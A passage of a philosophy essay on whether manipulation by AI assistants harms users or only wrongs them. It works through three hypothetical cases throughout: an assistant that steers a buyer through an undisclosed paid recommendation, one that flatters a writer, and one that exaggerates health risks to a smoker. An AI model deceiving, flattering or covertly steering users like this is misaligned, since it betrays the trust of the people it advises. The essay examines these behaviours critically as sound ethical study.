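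Turner and Eisikovits (2026) also count flattery by AI systems as a harm of this kind, and hold that it does both moral and epistemic harm. Epistemic harm is harm to a person as someone who forms beliefs and tries to know things. The writer's false belief about his story is a simple example. Moral harm is easier to imagine when users ask about their own conduct. If a user asks whether he treated his sister unfairly and the AI system tells him he did nothing wrong, he may never apologise to her.

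*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides the harms of persuasion into outcome harm, which comes from what the persuasion leads to, and process harm, which comes from the manipulative elements in how it works. An assistant that gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily does no process harm, but it may do outcome harm if the person then develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always does process harm on this scheme, whether or not it also does outcome harm.

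El-Sayed and colleagues start from the common view that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts morally against an act but can be outweighed. They say it is wrong because it fails to respect the target's autonomy, and they infer that, on many accounts, some harm is inherent in the process. Akbulut and colleagues go further, saying that manipulation always creates process harm because it does not respect the target's deliberative autonomy, which makes it "pro tanto harmful". But a failure of respect is a wrong, and neither paper explains why it must also set back the user's interests. The words that El-Sayed and colleagues quote in support are about wrongness. The same words appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, which goes on to say that some manipulation does not harm its victims.

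An attempt at manipulation can be disrespectful without clearly harming its target. Suppose the buyer already knows about the payment and ignores the recommendation. The assistant tried to get around her judgement, but her judgement worked, and it is hard to say which of her interests the attempt set back. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless write that manipulation attempts can harm people regardless of their impact. In their experiments, they count how often the model used manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, but this measures the model's behaviour. To measure a loss of autonomy, they would have to study the users, for instance by checking whether people could explain afterwards what had influenced them. The difference matters in practice because the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was at changing what people believed and did.

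"Autonomy" can mean a right or a condition. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, describes Feinberg's version of the right as a personal sovereignty under which each person must decide about their own life "for better or worse". Someone can violate such a right without making its holder worse off. "Harm to autonomy" is therefore another name for a wrong if it means violating this right, but it may be a harm if it means that the user can no longer judge well, or judged badly on this occasion because of the influence. Raz uses both meanings. He says that manipulation distorts decisions, and also that it has come to express contempt for people regardless of its consequences, which is a complaint about how someone treated them.

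The coin toss from the previous section helps to separate harm from wrong. If the assistant had secretly tossed a coin, the buyer would have been just as mistaken about why it recommended that laptop, and just as unable to allow for the real reason. If the harm lies in losing true belief, the coin toss and the payment harm her equally. Most people find the payment much worse, which suggests they are objecting to a wrong. A defender of the harm view can answer that self-government means independence from other people's purposes, and that a coin has no purposes. This reply is fair, but it makes the loss depend on who influenced her and why, which makes it similar to a violation of a right.

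Process harm remains a useful idea. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs partly by how likely they are to degrade a person's decision-making, and a user whose decision-making is degraded has lost something. But their argument doesn't show that manipulation always harms the user. They also have practical reasons for studying the process. Outcomes vary a lot between people, since counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and manipulation makes bad choices more likely. These reasons hold even if the process causes harm without being a harm in itself.

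### Whether content users lose anything

It seems presumptuous to tell satisfied people that they have suffered a loss. The buyer likes her laptop, and the writer enjoyed the praise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that users in general prefer and trust flattering answers.

But satisfaction is weak evidence that someone is unharmed when it depends on not knowing what happened. The writer is pleased because he believes the praise. Nagel gives a more drastic example, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but almost everyone thinks something terrible has happened to him. The example shows only that being content doesn't rule out a loss. Whether the writer has suffered one depends on what well-being is.

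Hedonists say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a person's life goes. The praise gives the writer pleasure, and he never submits the story, so no rejection follows. If an honest reply would not have led to greater pleasure later, a hedonist must say that the flattery is good for him. Hedonists can still oppose flattery as a general practice, because other writers will send their weak stories to editors.

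On desire-based theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Feinberg distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which requires the wanted thing to happen, from the feeling of satisfaction. The writer feels satisfied, but his wish to have written a good story is unfulfilled. The assistant didn't cause that, though it did frustrate his wish for an honest opinion, if he had one. He may have wanted only encouragement, which he got. People who ask for feedback often want both, and may not know which they want more.

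Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists nearly always include pleasure, usually knowledge and achievement, and often autonomy. These theories suit the position best, because under them the writer can lose something good for him without noticing or missing it. A familiar difficulty is explaining why something should be good for a person who is indifferent to it. The theories also don't settle how much a true belief about one short story is worth compared with an afternoon's pleasure. The most plausible version gives little or no weight to trivia and much more to knowledge of oneself and one's work. On that version, the writer lost more than the buyer, whose false belief was about why a program favored one of two equally good laptops.

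The objection that contented users have not been harmed is therefore decisive only for hedonists, and they have to explain away Nagel's examples. Everyone else needs a way to tell which unnoticed changes are losses, preferably one that doesn't rely on a list drawn up by a philosopher or a company.

### Tarsney's test

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes asking what users would endorse if they were better informed. He wants a standard that applies to AI systems without attributing intentions to them or letting developers decide what is good for people. A person is in what he calls "semi-ideal conditions" when they have seen all the available information relevant to a question or choice and have had enough time to think about it. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions.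 He calls it manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse under the same conditions, for example by leading them to an option they would consider worse than the one they would otherwise have taken.

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the user gives to "yes" before the statement, p′ the probability afterwards, and q the probability they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

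|p′ − q| > |p − q|

Invented numbers show how this works in the three cases:

| User | Claim | p | p′ | q | Distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered buyer | The sponsored laptop will last longer than the other | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | rises from 0 to 0.2 |
| Flattered writer | The story is good enough to publish | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | rises from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Frightened smoker | Smoking will kill her if she continues | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | rises from 0.3 to 0.4 |

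With these figures, all three replies are deceptive, and the reply to the writer is deceptive by the widest margin. None is clearly manipulative. An informed buyer would not consider the sponsored laptop a worse choice, and an informed smoker would be glad to quit. The reply to the writer would be manipulative if it stopped him from revising a story that he would, on reflection, have wanted to revise.

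The result for the smoker depends on the size of the exaggeration. If it had raised her estimate only to 0.7, she would have ended up 0.2 from the informed figure instead of 0.3, and the reply would not count as deceptive even though it still overstated the risk. This is defensible as a measure of harm, because her belief would have become more accurate. It fits less well with Tarsney's aims, because he wants to rule out AI systems that deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise.

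Tarsney defines "available" information as information available to humanity at large, such as what is on the public internet. If the payment in the buyer's case is secret, even the semi-ideal buyer doesn't know about it. The test can then detect the effect on her beliefs about the laptops, but not her mistake about whose interests the advice served. Including the company's private records would fix this but make the test harder to run, and Tarsney chose his conditions so that researchers could roughly reproduce them with real people.

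The test also doesn't require people to reason well. Imagine a vain writer who reads a hundred honest criticisms of his story, thinks about them for a month, and still considers it excellent. His q is high, so under the test the assistant's praise moved him towards it and didn't deceive him. Tarsney deliberately leaves out a requirement of good reasoning because somebody would have to decide what counts as reasoning well, which he thinks invites paternalism. The omission is acceptable in a rule that regulators might apply, but it is a serious drawback in a theory of harm, since the people most open to flattery may be the least protected. Changed preferences cause a similar problem, because an assistant that gradually altered what a user valued could also alter what the user would endorse after a month's reflection.

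Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model properly would take thousands of hours of human work at a minimum, so he suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context.

Tarsney offers this as a standard for deception and manipulation. Turning it into a test of harm requires the further premise that people have an interest in believing and choosing what they would endorse if they were well informed. This premise is modest, and much easier to accept than a full list of objective goods. But the test depends only on what users end up believing and choosing. Tarsney does not object to an assistant so trustworthy that people follow its advice without deliberating, as long as they would endorse the results. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake will think these users may have lost something.

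### Whether manipulation reduces autonomy

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulated people lose any autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation does not deprive people of the ability to choose, and typically relies on their choosing for themselves. A buyer steered toward one of two laptops still compared them, listened to advice and made a decision. If autonomy is a capacity, she had as much of it after the conversation as before.

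One reply is that autonomy also includes being able to achieve the ends one has chosen, and false information reduces that ability even in someone whose values and reasoning are sound. This applies to the buyer who pays 100 dollars too much, because saving money was presumably one of her ends, but not to the original buyer, who wanted a suitable laptop and got one. To show that she was harmed, the defender has to say that people have an interest in exercising their autonomy properly on each occasion, with a correct understanding of their situation, as well as in keeping the capacity. Some people do care about that, but if Buss is right, the loss is considerably smaller, since one misinformed choice between equally good options matters much less than a reduced ability to choose.

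Other cases suggest that manipulation can increase autonomy. The same article describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at critical reflection. It also describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The frightened smoker may be another example. If she had wanted to stop for years but couldn't because she was addicted, the scare gave her more control over her life.

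Defenders can reply that the manipulation reduced the person's autonomy briefly but increased it more in the long run. The smoker decided to quit because of a false picture of the risks, and gained years of freedom from nicotine. On this reading, the influence was a pro tanto harm outweighed by a larger benefit. An accurate answer would have been better if it had worked equally well, but that doesn't prove that the exaggeration harmed her autonomy, because someone who thinks it only wronged her would also prefer the accurate answer. A simpler reason to prefer it is that it would have spared her some fear and a false belief.

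### The buyer, the writer and the smoker

On this view, the steered buyer suffers a very small harm, because she has a false belief about the advice she received and made one decision based on it. It is a harm overall because the other laptop was just as good, so the steering gave her nothing in return. But the loss is too small to explain most people's reaction to her case, and much of what is objectionable about the hidden payment seems to be how the company treated her.

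The flattered writer is the most convincing example of the three. He asked about a story he had written, received a false answer, and now takes pride in the story because of it. How much this harms him depends on how much he cares about writing well. If he cares a great deal, the loss could easily outweigh the pleasure of the praise, even if he never discovers the truth. If he wrote the story to pass the time on a train, he has lost very little, and the pleasure may well outweigh the loss.

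The assistant harmed the smoker in one respect, by giving her an inflated belief and more fear than the facts justified. But she also gained better health and perhaps freedom from an addiction, which outweigh the harm unless the plain facts alone would have made her quit.

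## The view that the user is wronged but not harmed

The comparative account and the autonomy account both depend on the steered buyer having lost something. But perhaps she lost nothing and still has a complaint, because the company behind the assistant broke a duty it owed her. If so, she would have that complaint even if the sponsored laptop had turned out to be the better of the two.

### The nap in the bed

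The standard example of a wrong without harm comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, and Edwards restates it in *Harm Principles*. Someone enters your home without permission, naps in your bed and leaves. You never find out, and the visit has no discernible effects. Even so, the intruder seems to have wronged you.

Ripstein aimed the example at John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the rule that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. The moral part of his argument does not depend on any view about the law:

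1. The nap does you no harm, since nothing in your life goes worse because of it.
2. The nap wrongs you, because it was up to you who sleeps in your bed.
3. So someone can wrong you without harming you.

Ripstein explains the second step by saying that owners have a kind of authority. In *Property and Sovereignty*, he describes ownership as a relation in which the owner is entitled, within limits, to tell others what to do. People have similar authority over their bodies. Gardner explains in *Ripstein on Private Authority* that this authority includes the power to forbid and to permit. If someone naps on your property without your permission, they wrong you, even if the nap is physically identical to one you allowed.

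Someone who thinks all wrongs are harms will deny the first step. Edwards points out that on Feinberg's account an unnoticed trespass can set back one of the owner's interests, in which case the intruder did harm you. Joseph Raz would allow us to compare your situation with the one you were entitled to, which included a bed that strangers stay out of. By that comparison, the nap harmed you. But then we have to know what you were entitled to before we can say whether anyone harmed you, so the harm can't explain why the nap was wrong.

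Another reply is that the intruder took a small risk with your safety, since you might have come home and been frightened. That may be a good reason to forbid trespassing, but Ripstein objects that explanations of this sort do not adequately explain "the wrong I commit against you". Your complaint would be just as good if the intruder had made sure you were abroad for a month.

### From the bed to the laptop

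The steered buyer's case has the same structure. The steering left her no worse off, and she doesn't know about the payment. But it was up to her whether to take advice from someone paid by the maker, and the company made that decision for her by hiding the payment. So the company wronged her without harming her.

Steering a buyer's choice is less like napping uninvited in someone's house than it first appears. A house has a clear boundary, and entering it uninvited is trespassing, even if done quietly. But people influence one another all the time without asking permission, and the buyer did ask for advice. The nap example shows that some wrongs are harmless, but we need another argument to show that steering is one of them.

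Breakey (2023) discusses a closer parallel, in which Anna is arguing with Bob, who has agreed to discuss the question. She gives him accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but withholds some facts because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey argues that she is still guilty of manipulating him. The buyer has a stronger complaint than Bob, because Anna was trying to lead Bob to the truth, while the company kept quiet about the payment for its own profit.

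It also matters that the buyer came to the assistant for advice. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. An adviser who secretly takes the laptop maker's money violates those terms, whereas a salesperson on the maker's own stand can praise the laptop without doing so, because everyone knows who pays the salesperson.

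The company might reply that something was bound to tip the buyer's choice, because the assistant had to mention one laptop first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to improve people's choices. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The rival would have been jostled anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

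### Why the smoker is the hardest case for harm-based views

On this view, an act can wrong someone even if it leaves them better off. The frightened smoker is much better off, so if wronging someone consisted in harming them, the assistant's exaggeration would not have wronged her. But if she found out about the exaggeration, she could be glad that she quit and still say that the assistant should have told her the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

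Two changes to the story cast doubt on the natural reply that the wrong consists in the smaller harm of her false belief and needless fear, which her better health outweighs. If an accurate answer had frightened her just as badly, nobody would have wronged her. If the assistant had passed on a medical journal's honest mistake, she would have had both the fear and the false belief, but it is hard to see who would have wronged her. Since the harm can remain without the wrong, the two cannot be the same.

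Harm still matters, since an exaggeration that also ruined her health would have been a worse wrong. The argument also depends on the judgement that the assistant wronged her, which not everyone shares. People who think only consequences matter can say she has nothing to complain about, and that any uneasiness comes from imagining other smokers whom such tactics would hurt. But they have to accept that a company may lie to its users whenever it correctly predicts that the lie will do good overall. Most people will find that harder to believe than the claim that the assistant wronged her.

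### Renzo on using a person's own reasoning

Defenders of this position must explain what the wrong is if it isn't a harm. Many start from Immanuel Kant's idea that people must not treat each other merely as means. Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, argues on Kantian grounds that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. This objection is separate from his point about welfare. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

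Massimo Renzo develops this idea in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. He argues that manipulators rely on their victims' reasoning rather than bypass it. The laptop maker's plan works only if the buyer compares the machines, listens to the advice and draws a sensible conclusion from it, so the maker benefits from her ability to reason. Renzo says that the manipulator coopts a person's practical agency, the capacity to act for reasons, and turns it against itself.

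On Renzo's definition, a manipulator may cause people to do something they have no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The buyer did the right thing for the wrong reason if she chose the sponsored laptop because she took the advice to be impartial. In that case "against itself" applies to her, even though the laptop was suitable.

Renzo extends the account to well-meant manipulation. He argues that if I manipulate you into reaching a goal of your own, I make your happiness my end, but I don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your goals. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. On this account, the assistant wronged the smoker even if the company's only motive was her health.

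This part of the account is less convincing. A friend who tells the smoker the plain facts, hoping that she will quit, also has an end in mind for her, and nobody objects to the friend. The difference is the exaggeration, so the account depends on whether exaggerating interfered with her response to her reasons. That depends on which reasons we mean, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for all accounts of this type. She had excellent health reasons to quit, and the exaggeration made her act on them. But it made her reasoning worse if we judge that reasoning by how well her beliefs followed the evidence.

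The flattered writer is also a hard case for Renzo's account, because it concerns reasons for action and the writer did not act on the praise. The account would apply if the company intended the flattery to keep him coming back. It also requires an intention, which an AI system may not have, although *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that technology without intentions can manipulate people.

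### Gibert on the infringement of other rights

Sophie Gibert thinks that accounts based on reasoning are fundamentally mistaken. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right of the target's. She calls this the Reductive View. By rights, she means rights against interference by other people.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a critical reply to Gibert, describes the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts making risky, bad plays. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. Each of them makes somebody's reasoning worse, and Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong. If she is right, making a person's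 reasoning worse cannot be what makes manipulation wrong.

To apply her view, we have to identify the right that the assistant infringed in each case. This is easiest for the writer, who had a right not to be lied to but was given a false opinion when he asked for one. The smoker has the same complaint, but hers is more serious because the lie concerned her own body and what she should do about it.

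The buyer's case is harder because everything the assistant told her may have been true. In a similar case that Gibert discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue wouldn't want him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. The assistant did much the same to the buyer when it left out the payment, which invited her to conclude that nobody had paid for the recommendation.

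So Gibert can explain all three cases as instances of lying or misleading, without defining manipulation. That is a considerable advantage given how badly the definitions have fared. Her view has more trouble with a companion app that shows its user a reproachful message at every attempt to log off. Suppose the user knows that the app is a program with no feelings to hurt, and still finds it difficult to leave. The app hasn't misled anyone. Either it has done nothing wrong, which is hard to accept, or the user has a right against this kind of pressure, which looks very much like a right against manipulation.

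### Douglas and the right to mental integrity

Thomas Douglas's book *Protecting Minds* (2026) defends a right against mental interference, also known as a right to mental integrity, which might fill this gap. A comparable right protects the body, so a stranger who strokes your hair on a bus wrongs you even if it doesn't hurt. Slipping a harmless mood-lifting drug into a colleague's coffee seems wrong for a similar reason, even if the colleague enjoys the effect. If people have this right, the app's reproaches could infringe it without deceiving anyone.

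Deciding what counts as interference is difficult. Almost every conversation changes somebody's mind, so a right against all uninvited influence would forbid most ordinary interactions. A narrower right has to separate interference from acceptable influence, and Gibert's saleswoman is a hard case because she changes how the ties look to the customer without telling him anything false.

The right against mental interference adds little in the three cases. All three users asked the assistant a question, and so invited it to influence them. They can object only to the kind of influence they got, and "it misled me" describes that objection more exactly than "it interfered with my mind". The right would matter more for users who are pressured or who never asked for advice.

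### Always wrong, pro tanto wrong or presumptively wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Anyone who thinks manipulation is always wrong all things considered would have to condemn the interrogator, however many lives the manipulation saved.

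A weaker claim is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. On this view, the interrogator acts rightly on balance, though an honest method would have been better if it had worked equally well. The weakest of the three claims is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong. Some situations cancel the presumption completely, and then nothing counts against the manipulation. For example, a footballer who feints to the left and runs to the right tricks a defender, but in football this is not even a small wrong.

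Marcia Baron combines the last two claims. She holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong and that, when that presumption is not rebutted, the wrong is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. This seems the best option because it lets us treat the footballer and the interrogator differently.

Gibert disagrees. In one of her examples, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards, and she takes this to show that the negotiator did not wrong him in any way. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking someone up is normally a serious wrong. The hostage taker forfeited his claim against being manipulated and being locked up when he took hostages.

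Cohen's point that no wrong-making feature is common to every case of manipulation is a good objection to the claim that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. It is a weaker objection to the claim that manipulation is presumptively wrong, because a presumption allows for exceptions.

For AI assistants, the practical issue is whether anything cancels the presumption. Parmer thinks competitive conventions can cancel it in games, court and business negotiations, though he notes that people dispute how much trickery the last two should allow. A company could fairly defend a talking advertisement by claiming that shopping is also a contest, in which buyers expect sales talk and discount it. That defence fails for an assistant that people consult because they believe it is on their side.

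### Asking to be encouraged

If the nap was wrong because you have the authority to forbid or permit it, your permission should remove the wrong, and a friend who naps in your bed with your consent does indeed do nothing wrong. Similarly, a writer who tells the assistant, "I'm about to give up, so just say something nice about this story," can't complain afterwards that it was too kind.

Gibert raises a problem for anyone who believes in a separate right against manipulation. A negotiator may play on the other side's ego, but may not shame a man into a bad deal by digging up sensitive information about him. If taking part in a negotiation waives the right against manipulation, she asks, why does it permit the first tactic and not the second? Parmer answers that people often waive rights selectively. Letting someone into a house, for example, doesn't permit them to break down the door. On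 Parmer's view, the man who was shamed has waived his complaint about manipulation but can still object to the violation of his privacy.

This answer also works for the writer. By asking for something nice, he allowed the assistant to dwell on the story's good points and perhaps overstate them a little, but not to tell him that a publisher would take the story or to sell him an editing service while he was feeling pleased. In the original case he only asked for an opinion, so he gave no such permission.

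Consent given in advance is more doubtful. The buyer may have accepted terms of service stating that some recommendations are sponsored. If she never read them, she did not knowingly permit anything, and the company was probably counting on that. The smoker could have given much better consent by telling the assistant to frighten her into quitting by any means. If it exaggerated a week later, it would have been doing what she asked, even if she had forgotten asking.

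### Whether the rights are invented for the purpose

Parmer objects that Gibert explains the wrong done to Tom too easily, by simply asserting a right against it. She says that Tom has a right not to be misled but no right against manipulation, and she offers no general theory of which rights people have. Parmer adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated. If Gibert is correct, they have all misdescribed what is bothering them, and she needs to explain why so many people make that mistake.

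The charge is fair as a criticism of an unfinished theory, but the right not to be misled is not new. It explains why it is wrong to wind back the mileage on a used car, or to tell a friend you loved her novel when you never opened it. Because the right explains so many unrelated cases, there is good reason to think it exists. The right to mental integrity has less of this support so far, though the drugged coffee case provides some.

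Gardner asks what justifies rights of this kind. He notes that owners often use their property badly, for example by leaving good houses empty, but a system that lets owners decide may still lead to better use overall than any alternative. A parallel defence of the right not to be misled would be that people make better decisions overall when they can rely on their advisers, even if a particular lie does some good.

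That defence weakens the position. If the right exists because misleading advice generally leads to bad decisions, then harm still explains the wrong, though it is the harm done by the general practice rather than by a single conversation. Ripstein would reject the defence. On his view, what others may do with your body and property depends on your permission, not on any independent standard of wise use. Gardner himself allows that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than wisely. That reasoning fits the smoker's case better, because she was entitled to accurate figures even if she would have read them and kept smoking.

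### Whether a harmless wrong is worth bothering about

A critic can accept all this and still think the wrong is trivial, because the buyer likes her laptop and what the company did has not made her worse off.

Defenders reply that someone who wrongs another person owes them a response even when there is no loss to compensate. If you discovered the nap from a security camera, you would expect an apology, and "but I didn't damage anything" would be a poor answer. Similarly, a landowner can win a trespass case in common-law courts without proving damage. The company could tell the buyer about the payment, apologise and offer to exchange the laptop. It could also give up the money it received from the maker, because it earned that money by misleading her, even though the money didn't come from her.

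Parmer uses the same idea to distinguish two kinds of justified act. Someone who breaks a promise to save many lives does the right thing but still owes the other person an apology or some reparation. The hostage taker is owed neither, because he forfeited his claim. The smoker's case is like the broken promise, because she did nothing to forfeit her claim to the truth. The company would therefore owe her an apology even if the exaggeration were justified.

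The reply shows that a wrong can be real even when it is small. A slanted laptop recommendation, for example, would call for only a brief apology.

### Verdicts on the three users

The steered buyer is the case this position explains best. The company let her believe that the advice was impartial when the maker had paid for it. That wronged her, and no benefit to her or anyone else outweighs it. The position also explains why the payment seems so much worse than the coin toss, since the company has obligations to her that a coin can't have.

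The assistant also wronged the flattered writer by giving a false answer to a sincere question. The wrong is slight if little depended on the answer, and there is no wrong if he was really asking for encouragement and the assistant had good reason to think so. Unlike the comparative account, this position does not depend on whether honest criticism would have improved his writing.

The exaggeration wronged the frightened smoker too, although it did her good. Whether it was wrong on balance depends on the alternatives. If the true figures would probably have been enough, nothing justified inflating them. If only a scare could have worked, the benefit to her health counts heavily in its favor, as the lives saved do in the interrogator's case. But the interrogator is protecting other people from the terrorist, while the smoker's decision was mainly about her own life. The assistant also could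 not have known that the truth would fail, because it never tried telling her.

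## The view that the harm lies in risk, dependence and many small effects

The outcome was good for the frightened smoker, but another smoker might have read the same answer, concluded that the damage was already done, and kept smoking. The steered buyer got a suitable laptop, but an assistant that recommends whatever earns its company money will eventually recommend a bad one to somebody. Judging this kind of influence by one conversation that happened to end well may therefore miss the harm it does.

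Three arguments build on this thought. The first is that exposing people to a risk harms them even if nothing goes wrong. The second is that effects too small to find in any one user can add up to harm across many users. The third is that a company's power over people who rely on its assistant is objectionable even if the company never abuses it. People often combine these arguments, but the arguments lead to different conclusions about who is harmed.

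### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman who plays one round of Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate as the target. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Suppose the housemate never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because the threatened injury doesn't happen and the person at risk knows nothing about it. Almost everyone thinks the woman did something terrible, but people disagree about whether she harmed her housemate.

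Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that such a risk harms the person exposed to it. On her view, as Rowe (2021) reports in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, they prefer not to face a chance of harm, and they are worse off when that preference is frustrated. If Finkelstein is right, the assistant harmed the buyer as soon as it gave her advice that was for sale, even if the laptop turned out to be good. This is a minority view. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of it but calls the opposite view dominant.

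Bowen's main objection to the argument from preferences is that people usually want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid what the risks might lead to. He compares this with a man who hopes for snow so that he can ski. If it snows and he never goes skiing, the snow did him no good, even though he hoped for it. Similarly, if the buyer wanted impartial advice only to get a good laptop, and she got one, the biased advice did her no harm. Bowen accepts that risk might harm someone who wants to avoid it for its own sake. But the roulette player's act would be just as serious if her housemate had no such desire, so the desire can't explain what is wrong with the act.

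It is also hard to say how large the buyer's risk was. If risk means how often things go wrong in a group of similar cases, its size depends on which group we choose. Perhaps one in five users who follow paid recommendations gets a worse product, but nobody whom the assistant steers to this laptop does. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that regulators have no good reason to rely on risk in this sense, and that imposing it should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

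John Oberdiek bases the harm on autonomy instead. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path, which takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody tries to. But the sleeping housemate wasn't choosing anything. A 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that once such a risk has passed, the person's options are back where they were. Oberdiek's idea works better for an assistant that leaves out every laptop whose maker hasn't paid, since its users have fewer options in front of them. However, those users have actually lost options, which would count as a loss even without any risk of a bad purchase.

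Rowe's own argument uses a machine that fires a gun at a man on a park bench if it draws ball 13 out of twenty. The man has a guardian who can predict perfectly that the machine will draw a different ball. The guardian would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, though paying something would be rational if the risk were itself a harm. One could object that nobody can make such predictions, but Rowe replies that the risk then consists in what people don't know, and that someone else's ignorance can't set back the man's interests.

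Counting risk as harm also gives strange totals. In an example of Bowen's, one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock and another faces a 25% chance of the same shock. Suppose that the shock does 100 units of harm, and that a risk does harm in proportion to its probability:

harm of the risk = probability × harm of the outcome

The risks then do 50 and 25 units of harm. If both people get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although the same thing happened to each. Finkelstein replies that the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then, as Bowen points out, getting the shock rather than escaping it adds only 50 units of harm for one person and 75 for the other, which is just as odd.

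Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes the more limited claim that people who deliberately expose someone to a risk, without consent and with the aim of doing harm, set back that person's interest in dignity. She avoids circularity by separating this harm from the harm they intend. This claim covers the roulette case if the woman hoped to hit her housemate, but not the laptop case, because the maker wants a sale and has no wish for the buyer to regret it. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but leaves open which ones do. Bowen objects that risking harm to people is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty.

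The critics have the stronger argument. A buyer who is lucky in this way has escaped a harm, so calling the buyer lucky doesn't show that risk is itself a harm. Risk still matters a great deal for judging the company. When it decided to sell recommendations, it couldn't know which users would end up with worse products, so we should judge that decision by the damage it was likely to do. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong even if the risk itself harms nobody.

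### Ten million slightly changed decisions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns up the current on every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. Once all have pressed, every victim is in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore effects just because nobody can perceive them. He also argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

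An AI assistant can have a small effect on a very large number of people. Suppose that ten million users are choosing between two laptops, and that steering raises each user's probability of choosing the sponsored one by 0.2 percentage points, from 50% to 50.2%. The expected number of changed decisions is

10,000,000 × 0.002 = 20,000

Sales of the sponsored laptop rise from about 5,000,000 to about 5,020,000. If the steering drove no buyers away, one in 251 buyers would otherwise have chosen the rival. So a buyer who suspects the assistant of changing her mind is probably wrong, and she has no way to find out. The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and the same shift among all of them would change 1.4 million decisions.

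Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change what any particular person does but has a significant effect on a group. They discuss systems that use people's data to target them with advertisements, recommendations and search results.

Whether the steering harms individual users depends on what they lose by deciding differently. If the sponsored laptop costs 100 dollars more and is no better, 20,000 people lose 100 dollars each, two million dollars in total. On the comparative account, the steering harmed every one of them, even though none of them can prove it. A polluted water supply can raise the same problem of evidence, since it may be clear that the pollution caused some of the cancers in a town but impossible to say whose. These are ordinary harms to people nobody can identify, so we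 don't need Parfit's argument to recognise them.

A user's choice may be partly a matter of chance, in which case there may be no fact about what that user would have done without the steering. We could still say that 20,000 more people overpaid than would have without it, but not that there are 20,000 particular people who would otherwise not have overpaid.

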